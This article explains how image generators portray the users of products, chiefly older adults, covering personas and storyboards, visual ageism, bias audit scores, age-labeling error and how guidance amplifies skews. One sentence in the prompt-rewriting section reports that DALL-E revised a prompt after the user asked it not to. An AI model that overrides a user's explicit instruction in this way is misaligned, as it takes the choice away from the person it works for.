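# How image generators depict the users of products, and how they misrepresent older adults

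## Why do designers ask image generators to draw users and their surroundings?

A text-to-image model, or image generator, produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. It has learned from a very large number of captioned pictures which visual features go with which words. When a prompt doesn't specify an attribute, such as a person's age, the picture still shows some value for it, called the model's default.

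Product designers, researchers and communications staff use image generators to illustrate who will use a product and in what surroundings. The pictures often leave out older people or rely on a few stereotypes, such as frailty, solitude and dated objects. They distort other groups of users in similar ways. Researchers have measured the content of generated pictures far more often than they have observed design teams using them, so the evidence about the images is stronger than the evidence about their effect on products.

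### The context of use and how designers picture it

Human-centered design means building a product around the people who will use it and the conditions they will use it in. Together, those people and conditions are usually called the context of use. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines this as the "combination of users, goals and tasks, resources, and environment". The environment includes technical, physical, social, cultural and organizational surroundings. Users also include people who maintain a product or train others to use it.

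ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), an earlier part of the same series, defines usability as the extent to which specified users can reach specified goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a specified context of use. By that definition, usability depends on the users, their goals and their surroundings as well as the device. Someone may have no trouble using a pill dispenser with a small screen in a bright kitchen but be unable to use it at night without glasses.

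A list of users, tasks and conditions is hard to discuss in a meeting, so designers present it through individual people. A persona is an invented individual who stands for a group of users. *StoryEnsemble* (Suh, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes a design tool in which a persona has a name, a location, needs and challenges, and an illustrative portrait. A scenario is a short written account of such a person using the product. A storyboard tells that story in a sequence of captioned pictures. A usage scene is any single picture of someone using a product in its setting.

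Designers pass these items on to colleagues, who then work from a user invented at the start of the project. *Interaction Design with Generative AI* (Muehlhaus and Steimle, 2024) places personas and scenarios in the first of four phases, the analysis of requirements. The study's ten participants worked on different phases in parallel, so the researchers gave participants in later phases made-up results from the earlier ones. Those developing concepts received two personas and a scenario, and those working on the physical design or the evaluation also received a storyboard. The tool that Suh and colleagues built automates this reuse by deriving a description of the character from an earlier item and applying it to later pictures to keep them consistent. An age that nobody chose for the portrait would therefore tend to reappear in the storyboard.

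### An example: a medication reminder

A written requirement for a hypothetical device that reminds people who live alone to take their medicine might read, "The device alerts the user at the set time and records whether the user has taken the dose." A programmer could start work from that sentence.

Drawing the scene leads the team to questions that the sentence leaves out. The owner won't hear the alarm from the shower if the device is on the kitchen counter. If the owner is holding a hot pan and can't press the button to confirm, the device records a late dose as missed. The tablets may be in a cupboard in another room. And because the owner lives alone, no one else will notice that the alarm has been sounding for ten minutes, so the team has to decide whether the device should contact anyone, and whom.

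A designer might ask an image generator for this scene with the prompt "a person who lives alone using a medication reminder at home". This wording is natural because the designer is thinking about the product. The table compares the prompt with the parts of the ISO definition.

| Part of the context of use | What the prompt states | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Users | One person, living alone | Age, sex, skin tone, build, clothing, glasses or a hearing aid |
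| Goals and tasks | Using the reminder | Whether the person is reading the alert, silencing it or swallowing a tablet |
| Resources | A medication reminder | Phone, wall unit or pill box; how new it looks; what else is within reach |
| Physical and technical environment | A home | Room, hour, lighting, distance to the medicine, other appliances |
| Social and cultural environment | Nobody else in the household | Visitors, a relative on a video call, signs of income or religion |

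Many people who take daily medicine and live alone are young. A student with epilepsy fits the prompt as well as an 82-year-old widower with high blood pressure. A written requirement or a stick figure in a hand-drawn storyboard can leave the person's age open, but a photorealistic picture has to show someone who looks a certain age. Either the prompt or the model's default determines that age, and viewers can't tell which from the picture.

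The prompt "a person who lives alone" is also likely to leave other users out of the picture. By ISO's definition, a daughter who refills the pill box every Sunday is a user, and so is a neighbor who resets the clock after a power cut. A team working from a picture without them may forget to design how the box is refilled.

### What a storyboard costs

Designers don't draw pictures of this kind more often mainly because drawing them takes too long. Suh and colleagues interviewed seven professional user-experience (UX) designers, with an average of about seven years of practice, for an hour each. All seven said that the work of making storyboards kept them from using the format as much as they would like. One valued storyboards because they give "a fuller picture" than text, but made them only when she had time to spare or needed help explaining a concept from beginning to end. Freelancers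 among them added that clients avoid asking for storyboards because they would have to pay for the hours.

One of the seven had already used ChatGPT to draw a storyboard for his clients and found that it made the job easier. But he had generated each frame separately, and their styles did not match. The first looked like a drawing, while others looked like photographs.

Image generators also appeal to designers because some users are hard to reach. In a separate survey of eight students, instructors and practitioners, one student told Suh and colleagues that integrating diverse perspectives was difficult and that projects sometimes overlooked whole groups. Generated personas, which have a small literature of their own, appeal for the same reason, as stand-ins for users a team finds hard to reach. But a team with no contact with a group will also find it hard to notice when its picture of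 that group is wrong. Muehlhaus and Steimle's participants encountered stereotyped users and scenarios, among other difficulties, in the early phases of design.

Seven interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and the researchers were likely to ask about cost because they were building a tool to make storyboards cheaper. A study of students gives a more complicated account of how designers use the generators. In *Co-Designing with Algorithms*, Sandhaus, Gu and colleagues (2025) interviewed members of a master's-level class on interactive devices that ran in the fall of 2023. The instructors permitted generative AI but did not encourage it. Four of the ten project groups interviewed had used it for storyboards.

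Some students had ChatGPT write the story or describe the frames, and one group then picked the descriptions they liked and drew them by hand. Others generated the frames one at a time, or the whole storyboard at once. Some generated only the background and drew the device and the person using it on top, so they still decided how to depict the user.

Two of the four groups cut back on using image generators or stopped during the course. One student thought that drawing by hand would have been "so much faster". The same student said that drawing had helped them explore the design more deeply, because it raised questions such as whether anyone would really want the device on their wrist, and where. The complaint about speed concerns the tools of 2023 and may no longer hold. The point about exploring the design is harder to dismiss, because designers using a better generator would still skip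 those questions.

In another interview, a student first said that the group had made everything in an early assignment itself, then looked at the file, recognized AI-generated pictures and attributed them to a teammate. According to Sandhaus and colleagues, only one group had documented its use of AI in its project files, although the class policy required everyone to do so. Once a team has lost track of where a picture came from, it can no longer find out whether anyone chose the user's age.

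### How many designers use image generators

The best available figure for how many designers generate images comes from Designlab, a company that sells design courses. For *AI in UX & Product Design* (2026), it surveyed over 200 UX and product designers in its own community in late 2025. Of these, 17.3% used Midjourney and the same share used Adobe Firefly, both known mainly for generating images. Between 17% and about 35% therefore used at least one of them, depending on how many used both. The share who generate images is probably higher, because 83.5% used ChatGPT, which also produces images. The survey did not separate that use from writing or research.

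Designlab found that designers had adopted AI less for visual design and asset generation than for text, but the share using it for prototypes and wireframes (rough screen layouts) had risen from about 20% to 57.3% within a year. Designlab also did not ask specifically about pictures of users.

These figures vary a good deal depending on who is surveyed. Only about 6% of Designlab's respondents had not integrated AI into their design process at all, whereas 52% of designers used AI in some part of their work in a survey of the creative industries reported by Dezeen, an architecture and design magazine.

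When UX Tools (2026) surveyed designers in spring 2026 about how far they trust AI output, 34.2% of the 1,477 answers were that they treated it as a first draft to edit heavily, and 29.2% were that they used it for exploration only. Personas and storyboards belong to the exploratory part of a project, where many designers already consider AI output safe to use. People also least expect pictures to be exact at this stage, so a wrong age or an odd kitchen can pass without comment. The demand for these images may shift, though. Designer Fund (2026), an investor in design-led companies, noted in its own survey a move from static deliverables toward prototypes, which would leave less room for storyboards of any kind.

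### Design misrepresented older users before the generators existed

Criticism of how designers portray older people began about a decade before image generators were widely used. It came largely from within human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers and how to design for them. In *HCI and Older Adults*, Lazar, Brewer and Knowles describe what they call a critical turn in the early 2010s, when several researchers objected that the field treated older adults as incapable of using technology, all alike, and chronically ill and in need of care.

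In 2013, Yvonne Rogers and Gary Marsden described a "rhetoric of compassion" that framed older people as uniformly worse off than others and ignored what they contribute. That year, Jeannette Durick and her co-authors listed six myths about older people and technology, including that older people are socially isolated and cannot learn to use mainstream devices. In 2015, John Vines and colleagues analyzed more than 600 papers from thirty years of HCI research on aging and found four recurring ways of talking about the subject. Papers presented aging as an economic burden that technology could lighten, older people's social lives as shrinking, older people as a single group, and old age as a set of deficits to make up for.

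This criticism applies to medication reminders in particular. Lazar and colleagues count tools that help people manage their own medicines among the mainstays of HCI research on aging, alongside systems to reduce loneliness among older people who live alone. A designer who pictures the user of a medication reminder as a frail person alone in a dim room repeats a scene that the research literature had described for years.

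The critics accept that age makes a difference, but they dispute the explanation. In the United Kingdom, 25% of people aged 65 or over had no internet access at home in 2023, against 7% of those aged 55 to 64. Among older adults who were not online, 69% said they did not want or need to be, and 20% gave cost as a reason. Lazar and colleagues also gather studies of older bloggers, members of maker groups and more than 500 older people learning to program. An accurate set of personas would include a programmer, someone who struggles with small buttons, and someone who sees no use for the medication reminder and keeps the tablets next to the kettle. The review is not systematic, and Lazar and colleagues warn that, because they work in the United States and Britain, they are likely to miss nuances of other cultures.

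"Older adult" is a loose term. The World Health Organization starts the category at 60 and the Pew Research Center at 65, while the American association AARP represents people aged 50 and over, so a single drawn figure cannot represent everyone the term covers.

The corresponding concept for pictures is visual ageism. Ivan and Loos, in *The marketing of technology products for older people*, define it as the social practice of underrepresenting older people visually "or misrepresenting them in a prejudiced way". Pictures of the medication reminder would underrepresent older people if every user were thirty, and misrepresent them if the only older user sat slumped beside a rotary telephone.

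Ivan and Loos reviewed studies from 2011 to 2021 on how marketing for technology products portrays older people. According to an article in COMeIN, a magazine of the Open University of Catalonia, such campaigns tend to associate older people, men more so than women, with cars and other mechanical or older technologies, and the older people they show are mostly white and middle-class. Pictures like these were already widespread by 2022, when image generators trained on published pictures came into general use.

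## What counts as misrepresenting a user group, and how is it measured?

Visual ageism, as Ivan and Loos define it, covers omission and stereotyping. Usage scenes can also make all the members of a group look alike, or get a device or a posture wrong. The table gives an example of each of these four faults, again using the medication reminder.

| Fault | Example in scenes of a medication reminder | Evidence that reveals it |
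|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nobody in fifty scenes looks older than 60 | The share of each age group across many images |
| Stereotyping | Older users appear only while a nurse or daughter operates the device for them | A comparison of what older and younger figures do |
| Uniformity | Every older user is a thin white man with white hair and a cardigan | The variety among the older figures alone |
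| Factual error | The dispenser has no opening for the tablets, or the user grips a walking frame that faces backward | One image and someone who knows the equipment |

Correcting one kind of misrepresentation can introduce another. In *AI-Generated Images for representing Individuals* (2025), designers using Midjourney 5.2 found that it often drew older people inaccurately or not at all. To get figures of advanced age, they added words such as "stooped" and "frail" to the prompt. Images made this way include older people but show only frail ones.

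Researchers look for these faults with audits, which generate many images from fixed prompts and count what the images show. To detect stereotyping, an audit has to compare groups. In *EmergencyBias*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated scenes of accidents and recorded whether the nearest bystander helped. They divided each group's rate of helping by the sum of all the groups' rates and measured how far the resulting shares were from equal. The same method works for scenes of people using products. Suppose younger figures operate the reminder themselves in 90% of images and older figures in 30%. Dividing each rate by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25, each 0.25 away from the equal share of 0.5, so the score is 0.25. It would be zero if both groups operated the reminder equally often.

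The comparison needs a control, because otherwise an auditor who finds older users sitting alone in dim rooms can't tell whether the generator draws everyone that way. *Biases in an artificial intelligence image-generator's depictions of healthy aging and Alzheimer's* recorded the mood, sex, posture and surroundings of both older figures and figures from control prompts.

*Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured the uniformity of written personas by the share in the most common category and by Shannon entropy, which is zero when every persona falls into the same category and highest when all categories are equally common. Across 1.5 million personas for 41 occupations, it found less variety within each occupation than in US labor statistics. Both measures need only counts, so they also apply to pictures.

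### One plausible picture, fifty skewed ones

Misrepresentation lies in the distribution of a generator's repeated outputs, so a single picture of a 30-year-old using a medication reminder is not an error. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about fictional characters in text, which have no true sex or ethnicity for a single output to get wrong. Tang and colleagues define bias in images the same way.

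A few pictures are not enough to tell whether a generator underrepresents older adults. Suppose that 22% of a product's possible users are 65 or over, and that a generator picks the person in each picture at random from them. Four pictures would then include no older person 37% of the time (0.78 to the fourth power). Fifty pictures would include none about four times in a million. A designer who sees only young adults in four pictures has therefore learned almost nothing about the generator, but fifty such pictures would be strong evidence of a skew. The frames of a storyboard count as a single draw because they repeat one character.

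Chance also affects the scores. Ten images can't divide evenly into three age groups, so even an unbiased generator will score above zero. Zheng and colleagues therefore calculated the range of scores that chance alone would produce if the models matched the standard exactly. The smallest score they observed was more than fifteen times the upper end of that range.

### The Demographic Bias Score

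Tang and colleagues measure omission with the Demographic Bias Score (DBS). For an attribute with n categories, where p_i is the share of images in category i, it is:

DBS = (1/n) Σ |p_i − 1/n|

The score is the average gap between each category's share and an equal share. Equal shares are one possible reference distribution, the mix of people against which an audit compares a set of images. To use another mix, replace 1/n with r_i, the reference share of category i:

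DBS = (1/n) Σ |p_i − r_i|

In this invented example, an image generator draws users of a hearing-aid app. Of the people it draws, 70% look under 40, 25% look 40 to 64, and 5% look 65 or over.

| Compared with | Under 40 | 40 to 64 | 65 or over | DBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.24 |
| The general population | 45% | 33% | 22% | 0.17 |
| The app's users | 15% | 25% | 60% | 0.37 |

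For the app's users, the three gaps are 0.55, 0 and 0.55, which average 0.37. The same images therefore look more than twice as skewed when compared with the app's users as when compared with the population. The seven models in Tang and colleagues' study averaged 0.27 for age in accident scenes, measured against equal shares.

Total variation distance, a related measure, is easier to interpret. It is half the sum of the gaps, which equals the share of images that would have to show someone from another group for the set to match the reference. In the example, that is 25 images in 100 when the reference is the population and 55 in 100 when it is the app's users. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compared generated images with US Census shares by race. The two closest models, Flux Schnell and Imagen-4 Fast, had an average distance of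 about 0.31.

The highest possible DBS depends on the number of categories. Measured against equal shares, it is 0.44 with three age bands and 0.24 with seven, so a score of 0.24 is moderate with three bands but the worst possible with seven. The score also doesn't show which age groups are over-represented. Against equal shares, it would be the same if 70% of the invented figures were 65 or over and 5% were under 40, or the reverse.

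Pooling images before scoring them can completely hide a gender skew. If every figure in a kitchen is a woman and every figure in a workshop is a man, a pool with equal numbers of each is balanced. In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoid this by scoring each prompt separately and then averaging the scores. They also give each prompt a score from −1 (all women) to +1 (all men), which shows the direction of the skew.

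### Which reference distribution?

Tang and colleagues note that audits commonly assume equal shares for each group when the prompt doesn't specify an attribute. This standard requires no population data, but Zheng and colleagues point out that the result depends on how the auditor draws the categories. With three age bands, the oldest starting at 65, people aged 65 or over should make up a third of the images. If the auditor splits that band at 80, they should make up half.

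Population shares count each person once, however the auditor groups people, but the auditor still has to choose a population. *Age does matter* (Linares-Lanzman, Carbonell Mateo and colleagues, 2026) compared pictures from Midjourney with United Nations figures in which people aged 65 or over make up 14% of the world's adults. A team designing for a country with an older population would need a higher figure.

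The choice of standard can change the result substantially. Zheng and colleagues asked six language models to invent a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women are 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, and an equal split would be 50.0%. Women are overrepresented by all three standards, but the smallest excess is about 44 percentage points compared with actual chief executives and about 27 compared with the other two. In a larger test on race, religion and sexual orientation, using equal shares instead of population shares changed individual scores by an average of 0.28 to 0.36, depending on the model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

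Zheng and colleagues distinguish a reference, which records what a population looks like, from a target, which someone has argued the outputs should match. When a prompt names a place and a role and the image has no special purpose, they defend population shares as the target because the image represents the residents, and each resident should count equally. They reject the demographic mix of people who currently hold a job as the default target because it results partly from barriers to entry and discrimination. They say anyone who wants to reproduce that mix has to give a reason, such as simulating a workforce. Van der Linden and colleagues likewise treat labor statistics as a description, not an ideal.

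Their objection also applies to products. If the hearing-aid app has tiny buttons, many older people will have given up on it, and its current users will be younger than hearing-aid wearers as a whole. Pictures that match the current users would hide the failure the team most needs to see. The people the product is meant to serve are a better reference for a design team, and the team has to estimate that mix itself.

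A company that makes a general image generator, by contrast, doesn't know the product or its market. Population shares are a reasonable default for a prompt like "a person making breakfast", but not for one that mentions a hearing aid. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, leave the decision to the user rather than claim to know the correct target. Their system lets the user choose equal shares, population statistics or a custom mix, then rewrites the prompt in those proportions and records the choice so that others can dispute it.

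A reference distribution can't determine who should appear in a single persona. A team might reasonably choose an 85-year-old with poor eyesight because she will run into problems that a typical user won't. Reference distributions matter for sets of pictures and for the habits that build up over many projects. The choice of distribution matters less when all the candidates lead to the same conclusion. In the invented example, 5% is too few older people by all three standards, so the choice affects only the size of the omission.

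### How audits assign age, gender and emotion

A drawn figure has no real age, so audits record its perceived age, the age a human rater or classifier assigns to it. Gender and emotion labels are also perceptions.

When people label the images, researchers check whether the labels agree. Lyu and colleagues had two annotators label 6,000 generated images as male or female, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.86. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, which matters when one category is rare. If two raters each called nine figures in ten "young" at random, they would agree 82% of the time, but their kappa would be zero. The annotators could not determine gender in 12.48% of the images, for example because the figure faced away or the image showed several people.

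Many audits now use a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, in place of human raters. Tang and colleagues had three such models label each image and took the majority answer. They compared the labels with those of four people on 400 images and reported 88.20% agreement. That figure covers behavior such as posture and calling for help, so it doesn't show how well the models judged age.

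Lyu and colleagues tested seven automatic gender detectors against their hand-labeled images, and none fully captured the actual bias. One that was supposed to exclude unclear images also excluded 80.9% of the clear ones and overstated one generator's bias by 26.95%. Adding an initial check for exactly one visible face reduced the error to between 0.47% and 1.23%.

There is less evidence about age. *VLAgeBench* (Sajib, Morol and colleagues, 2026) tested how well vision-language models estimate ages in real photographs. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was off by 4.93 years on average in a collection covering ages 0 to 116, and came within five years in 66% of cases. Newer models may do better. An average error of five years matters little for telling a 30-year-old from a 70-year-old, but it can put people near a cutoff such as 65 in the wrong group.

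Age estimates also tend to be too low for older people. In *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026), an age estimator underestimated the ages of people aged 70 or over by 5.0 years on average in the same photo collection, because its estimates skewed toward the middle of the range. *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation* (2026) reports that people make the same mistake, and that ages between 60 and 80 are especially hard to tell apart. An audit that compares perceived ages with census ages may therefore undercount older figures. It would be fairer to run the same labeler on photographs of real people whose ages match the census, and use that result as the reference.

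Emotion labels are the least reliable measure. In *Faces or Models?* (2026), five models that read facial expressions were 12 to 15 percentage points less accurate on older faces than on young ones. They also agreed with each other less on older faces (a kappa of 0.54, against 0.69 for young ones). They recognized happiness almost perfectly at every age, while the models trained on one of the datasets lost the most accuracy on disgust, fear and anger. A finding that older figures smile less is therefore more trustworthy than one that they look angry.

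Even how often the figures smile is open to dispute. The vision-language model that Linares-Lanzman and colleagues used found positive emotion less often in Midjourney's older figures than in figures whose age the prompt left open. But Midjourney's own tool for describing images used the word "smiling" 134 times for the older figures and 76 times for the others. One possible explanation is that the describing tool is more likely to use the word for an older face. Settling the question would require a sample labeled by people.

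*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) is a good model for such a check, although it concerns attractiveness. The researchers had 550 US adults rate 1,374 images, with about 20 ratings per image, and decided beforehand that their main automatic score would need a correlation of at least 0.50 with the human ratings. The three automatic scales had correlations of 0.607, 0.505 and 0.481. Because the third fell below 0.50, the researchers based their claims about human perception on the human ratings alone.

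Only 6.2% of those raters were 65 or older. *Recapitulation of Ageism in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images* recommends including older adults or gerontology experts among the people who evaluate pictures of older people.

### Is it legitimate to label invented people?

Some scholars object to any system that guesses a person's gender from a picture. In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) argue that such a guess never deserves any authority, because it takes away a person's right to determine their own gender. They also argue that a measurement built from many guesses can sometimes be accurate. For example, an employer who discriminates against women acts on the gender he perceives, so counting perceived gender can reveal the discrimination.

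Part of the objection doesn't apply to generated pictures, because there is no real person to misgender and perceived gender is the only kind a drawn figure has. Dong and Wang still see harm, because each label reinforces the idea that a certain look belongs to a certain gender. They advise researchers to define narrowly what they are labeling, report totals instead of judgments about individuals, and keep the classifier's probabilities instead of forcing a yes or no. If a classifier gives each of fifty figures a 40% chance of being 65 or over, the probabilities add up to an estimated twenty older people, while forced labels would count none. The estimate is only reliable if the classifier's probabilities are accurate.

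Dong and Wang confine their argument to gender but think that much of it may apply to age. For age, the harm could also distort the measurement. A classifier that has learned to associate old age with wrinkles and a stoop may label an upright 70-year-old in running shoes as 55. That person is then left out of the older group, making the group look frailer overall than the older people the generator drew. Tang and colleagues' method is vulnerable to this problem because it groups people by the label rather than by the age requested in the prompt. Grouping by requested age avoids the problem if the generator drew people of that age.

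## How does a generator fill in a person whom the prompt barely describes?

The prompt "a person checking a smartwatch in a kitchen" specifies a device, a room and an action. The generator supplies everything else, including how old the person looks. Several stages between the prompt and the picture can affect that age, but researchers have studied those stages much more closely for gender than for age.

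### From the prompt to the picture

Many of the generators in published audits are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to very many captioned pictures and adjust the model until it can predict the noise they added. To make a picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in a series of steps, and the prompt influences each prediction.

| Stage | What happens to the smartwatch prompt | How an age can enter |
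|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting (only in some products) | A language model expands the prompt into a longer description with lighting, clothes and furniture | The longer text may name an age or hint at one, for example with "busy young professional" |
| Text encoding | An encoder turns the words into lists of numbers | The numbers for "person" and "smartwatch" carry associations from the training material |
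| Denoising under guidance | The model removes noise, typically over 20 to 50 steps | The random starting noise affects who appears, and guidance exaggerates the age toward which the words lean |
| Output | A decoder turns the result into pixels, and the user often picks one of several pictures | A user who expects smartwatch owners to be young may pick the youngest |

Older generators used a fixed text encoder. Many newer ones use a language model, which processes the user's prompt together with a built-in instruction, the system prompt. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four generators of each kind on 1,024 prompts. Those with a language model drew less varied people. The system prompt also strengthened the association between neutral job titles and gender in the encoded text, before image generation began. The two groups differ in other ways, such as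 their training pictures, so the comparison can't show that the language model alone causes the difference.

Removing the system prompt from the generator Qwen-Image barely changed its skew toward particular ages. Park and colleagues measured skew with a score that runs from 0, when all categories are equally common, to 1, the greatest possible skew. Qwen-Image scored 0.978 for age with its system prompt and 0.966 without it. On a second set of prompts, its score rose slightly without the system prompt, from 0.877 to 0.886. Its age default must therefore come almost entirely from other parts of the system.

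During denoising, the image model settles some details before a viewer could see them. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about an unfinished picture by reading the image model's internal activity. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a version of a widely used open generator, to make each picture in 28 steps. At step 6, the language model could already answer many questions about details that the prompt had left open, more accurately than a vision-language model looking at a blurred preview. It could answer questions about scene layout, lighting and viewpoint early, while its answers about clothing, hair and color improved a good deal in later steps.

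Gray hair may therefore take shape later than the person's position at the kitchen counter. But a wrong answer at step 6 doesn't prove that a detail was still undecided, because the language model may have failed to recognize it. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), a study of simpler diffusion models, also found that color skews began to appear while the images were still very noisy.

### What captions leave out

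The encoder and the image model learn their associations from captioned pictures, many of which developers collected from the web. Caption writers tend to leave out what they consider ordinary. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured this habit in LAION, the collection used to train Stable Diffusion. Captions of mechanics mentioned gender for 68% of the women but only 30% of the men.

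Caption writers may treat old age in the same way. Suppose that 30 of 100 pictures of people in kitchens show older people, and that the captions mention age as unevenly as they mentioned the gender of mechanics. About 10 pictures of older people and 49 of younger people would then have captions that give no age. Older people would appear in only 16% of the pictures whose captions resemble an age-neutral prompt, compared with 30% overall. A model that learned this material perfectly would draw too few older people whenever the prompt says "a person". The example is hypothetical because Seshadri and colleagues counted words for gender, not age.

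Captions also leave out objects. In an article for the American Society on Aging, Andersen and Wajid show a stock photograph of a person using a rollator, a walking frame with wheels. The caption is "older person walking" and doesn't mention the rollator. A model trained on many such pairs can connect the rollator only with "older" and "walking". The rollator becomes part of what "older" looks like, and a prompt for an older person in a kitchen can then produce one even though the prompt didn't mention it. The photograph illustrates how this could happen, but Andersen and Wajid did not count captions or trace the effect in a particular model.

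Older people may also have been missing from the pictures that show new devices. AARP's *Media Image Landscape* (2019) drew on a random sample of 1,116 pictures from more than 2.7 million that had appeared on news sites, blogs and social media in 2018. AARP reported that only 5% of the pictures of people over 50 showed them interacting with technology, and these typically showed a younger person teaching an older one. Only 13% of the pictures of people aged 50 or over had a work setting, compared with 55% of those of younger people.

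The 5% figure is out of date. When AARP repeated the exercise with pictures from 2023, 33% showed people aged 50 or over with devices, and AARP now gave the 2018 share as 4%. The later sample contained more than 1,000 images and 500 videos of people in that age group. But generators learn from pictures that accumulated over many years, and LAION dates from 2022, so the improvement came too late for models trained on it. AARP's pictures also came from large publishers and brands, which supply only part of a web collection.

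### How guidance can turn 80% into 97%

A diffusion model that only followed its training material would often produce pictures that match the prompt loosely. Guidance corrects this. At each step, the model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the software exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

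When w is 1, the result is simply the prediction with the prompt, so guidance is off. Ordinary settings are much higher. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, used 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5.0 for SDXL, a later version. (Some papers, theirs included, write the rule with a w that is smaller by one.)

The effect on the mix of pictures is easier to see with probabilities. Let p(x) be the probability of a picture x among all pictures, and p(x|c) its probability among pictures that match the prompt c. Ideally, guided sampling would produce each picture with a probability proportional to

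p(x) · (p(x|c) / p(x))^w

Suppose there are only two kinds of picture, young and old. Young people appear in 60% of all pictures and in 80% of those that match the smartwatch prompt. With w = 3:

- Young: 0.6 × (0.8 / 0.6)³ = 1.42
- Old: 0.4 × (0.2 / 0.4)³ = 0.05

Young people therefore make up 1.42 / (1.42 + 0.05), or about 97%, of the output. Older people appeared in one in five of the matching pictures, but they appear in only about one in thirty of the generated ones. With w = 2, the young share would be 91%, and with w = 7.5 it would be above 99.9%.

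Guidance exaggerates the difference between the matching pictures and all pictures, so it can also favor the minority. Suppose that young people appear in 90% of all pictures and still in 80% of the matching ones. Older people are then more common among the matching pictures than among all pictures, and guidance at w = 3 reduces the young share to 44%. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) demonstrated such a reversal with pictures of colored digits. With guidance off, the share of red digits stayed within two percentage points of the training data, and the gap widened as guidance rose. The paper then tested a related form of guidance, in which a separate classifier steers the model. The same model exaggerated red or the opposite color, depending on which way the classifier had been biased.

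Real samplers only approximate the formula, because they apply the rule separately at every noise level and the steps don't combine into exactly the distribution it describes. The number of denoising steps also affects bias. In *How I Met Your Bias*, the same trained model produced less bias than its training data with few steps and more with many, although the quality of the digits hardly changed. At a guidance scale of 12, the model drew the usual color too often for the digits 0 to 5 and too rarely for 6 to 9. The 97% in the smartwatch example therefore shows how strong the effect can be in principle, but it isn't a forecast for any product.

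### When a language model writes the prompt

Some products rewrite the prompt before the image model receives it, and the user may not notice. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) reports a case in which DALL-E, an image generator from OpenAI, revised a prompt after the user had asked it not to. DALL-E's rewrites could also specify a person's ethnicity and gender. For the prompt "a scientist", DALL-E drew women in 76% of pictures and SDXL in 4%, while women make up about 30% of real scientists. Rewriting is a likely reason for DALL-E's high figure, but the two generators also differ in other ways.

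A rewriter could add ages in the same way. Checking this requires both the rewritten prompts and the pictures, and Spennemann (2025) had both in *Prompt fidelity of ChatGPT4o / Dall-E3 text-to-image visualisations*. The material included 230 pictures of museum curators. Given a request for "a typical curator" in a certain kind of museum, ChatGPT-4o wrote the full prompt and DALL-E 3 drew the picture. ChatGPT-4o then sorted the figures into age groups.

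ChatGPT named no age in 172 of the 230 rewritten prompts, and 170 of the resulting figures were in the age groups under 30, so their youth came from the image model. ChatGPT wrote "middle-aged" in the other 58 prompts, but only 9 of those figures were over 40, while 30 were between 30 and 40 and 19 were under 30. In a second set of 200 pictures, of women in creative and cultural jobs, 184 prompts named no age, and 170 of the resulting figures were under 30.

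The exact ages are doubtful. The classifier put 98 of the curators between 10 and 20, which suggests that it underestimated many of their ages, and some totals in Spennemann's tables don't add up. The comparison between prompts is more reliable because the same classifier estimated the ages in both groups. Nearly all the people depicted were under 30 when the prompt gave no age, compared with a third when it specified middle age. The images also came from an older system, DALL-E 3, which OpenAI replaced in ChatGPT with a new image model in March 2025. Spennemann presents the results as a baseline for comparison with later models.

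If a rewriter names an age, evidence from stories suggests it may choose a young one. In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) had three language models write 594 stories about everyday subjects such as online banking, transportation and making friends. A third of the prompts specified "an older adult", a third "a younger adult" and a third only "a person". In the 198 stories about "a person", the median age of the main character was 30. Only 6% of these characters were between 40 and 59. Fifteen were 60 or over, all of them in stories by Gemini 3 Flash.

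Another language model estimated most of these ages from clues such as career stage, because only 24% of the age-neutral stories stated one. The median was also 30 in the stories that did, so the estimates probably didn't cause this result. The median was 26 for stories about career growth and 38 for those about new technology, which is some evidence against a simple rule that gadgets make a character younger. Stories differ from image prompts, however, and a rewriter that follows its developer's instructions may behave differently from a model that invents a character freely.

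### Wording that names no age can still change it

The same neutral prompts produce people of different ages in different generators, so no single default age holds for all of them. In *A Unified Framework and Dataset for Assessing Societal Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2024), which tested models that are now old, DALL-E 3 drew people who looked 65 or over in 257 of 1,016 pictures, while SDXL did so in 9 of 1,016.

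The same generator can depict people of different ages depending on the job title in the prompt. In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023), which examined DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, people aged 40 to 60 made up at least 78% of the truck drivers and chief executives depicted. People over 60 were prominent among clergy and tax collectors.

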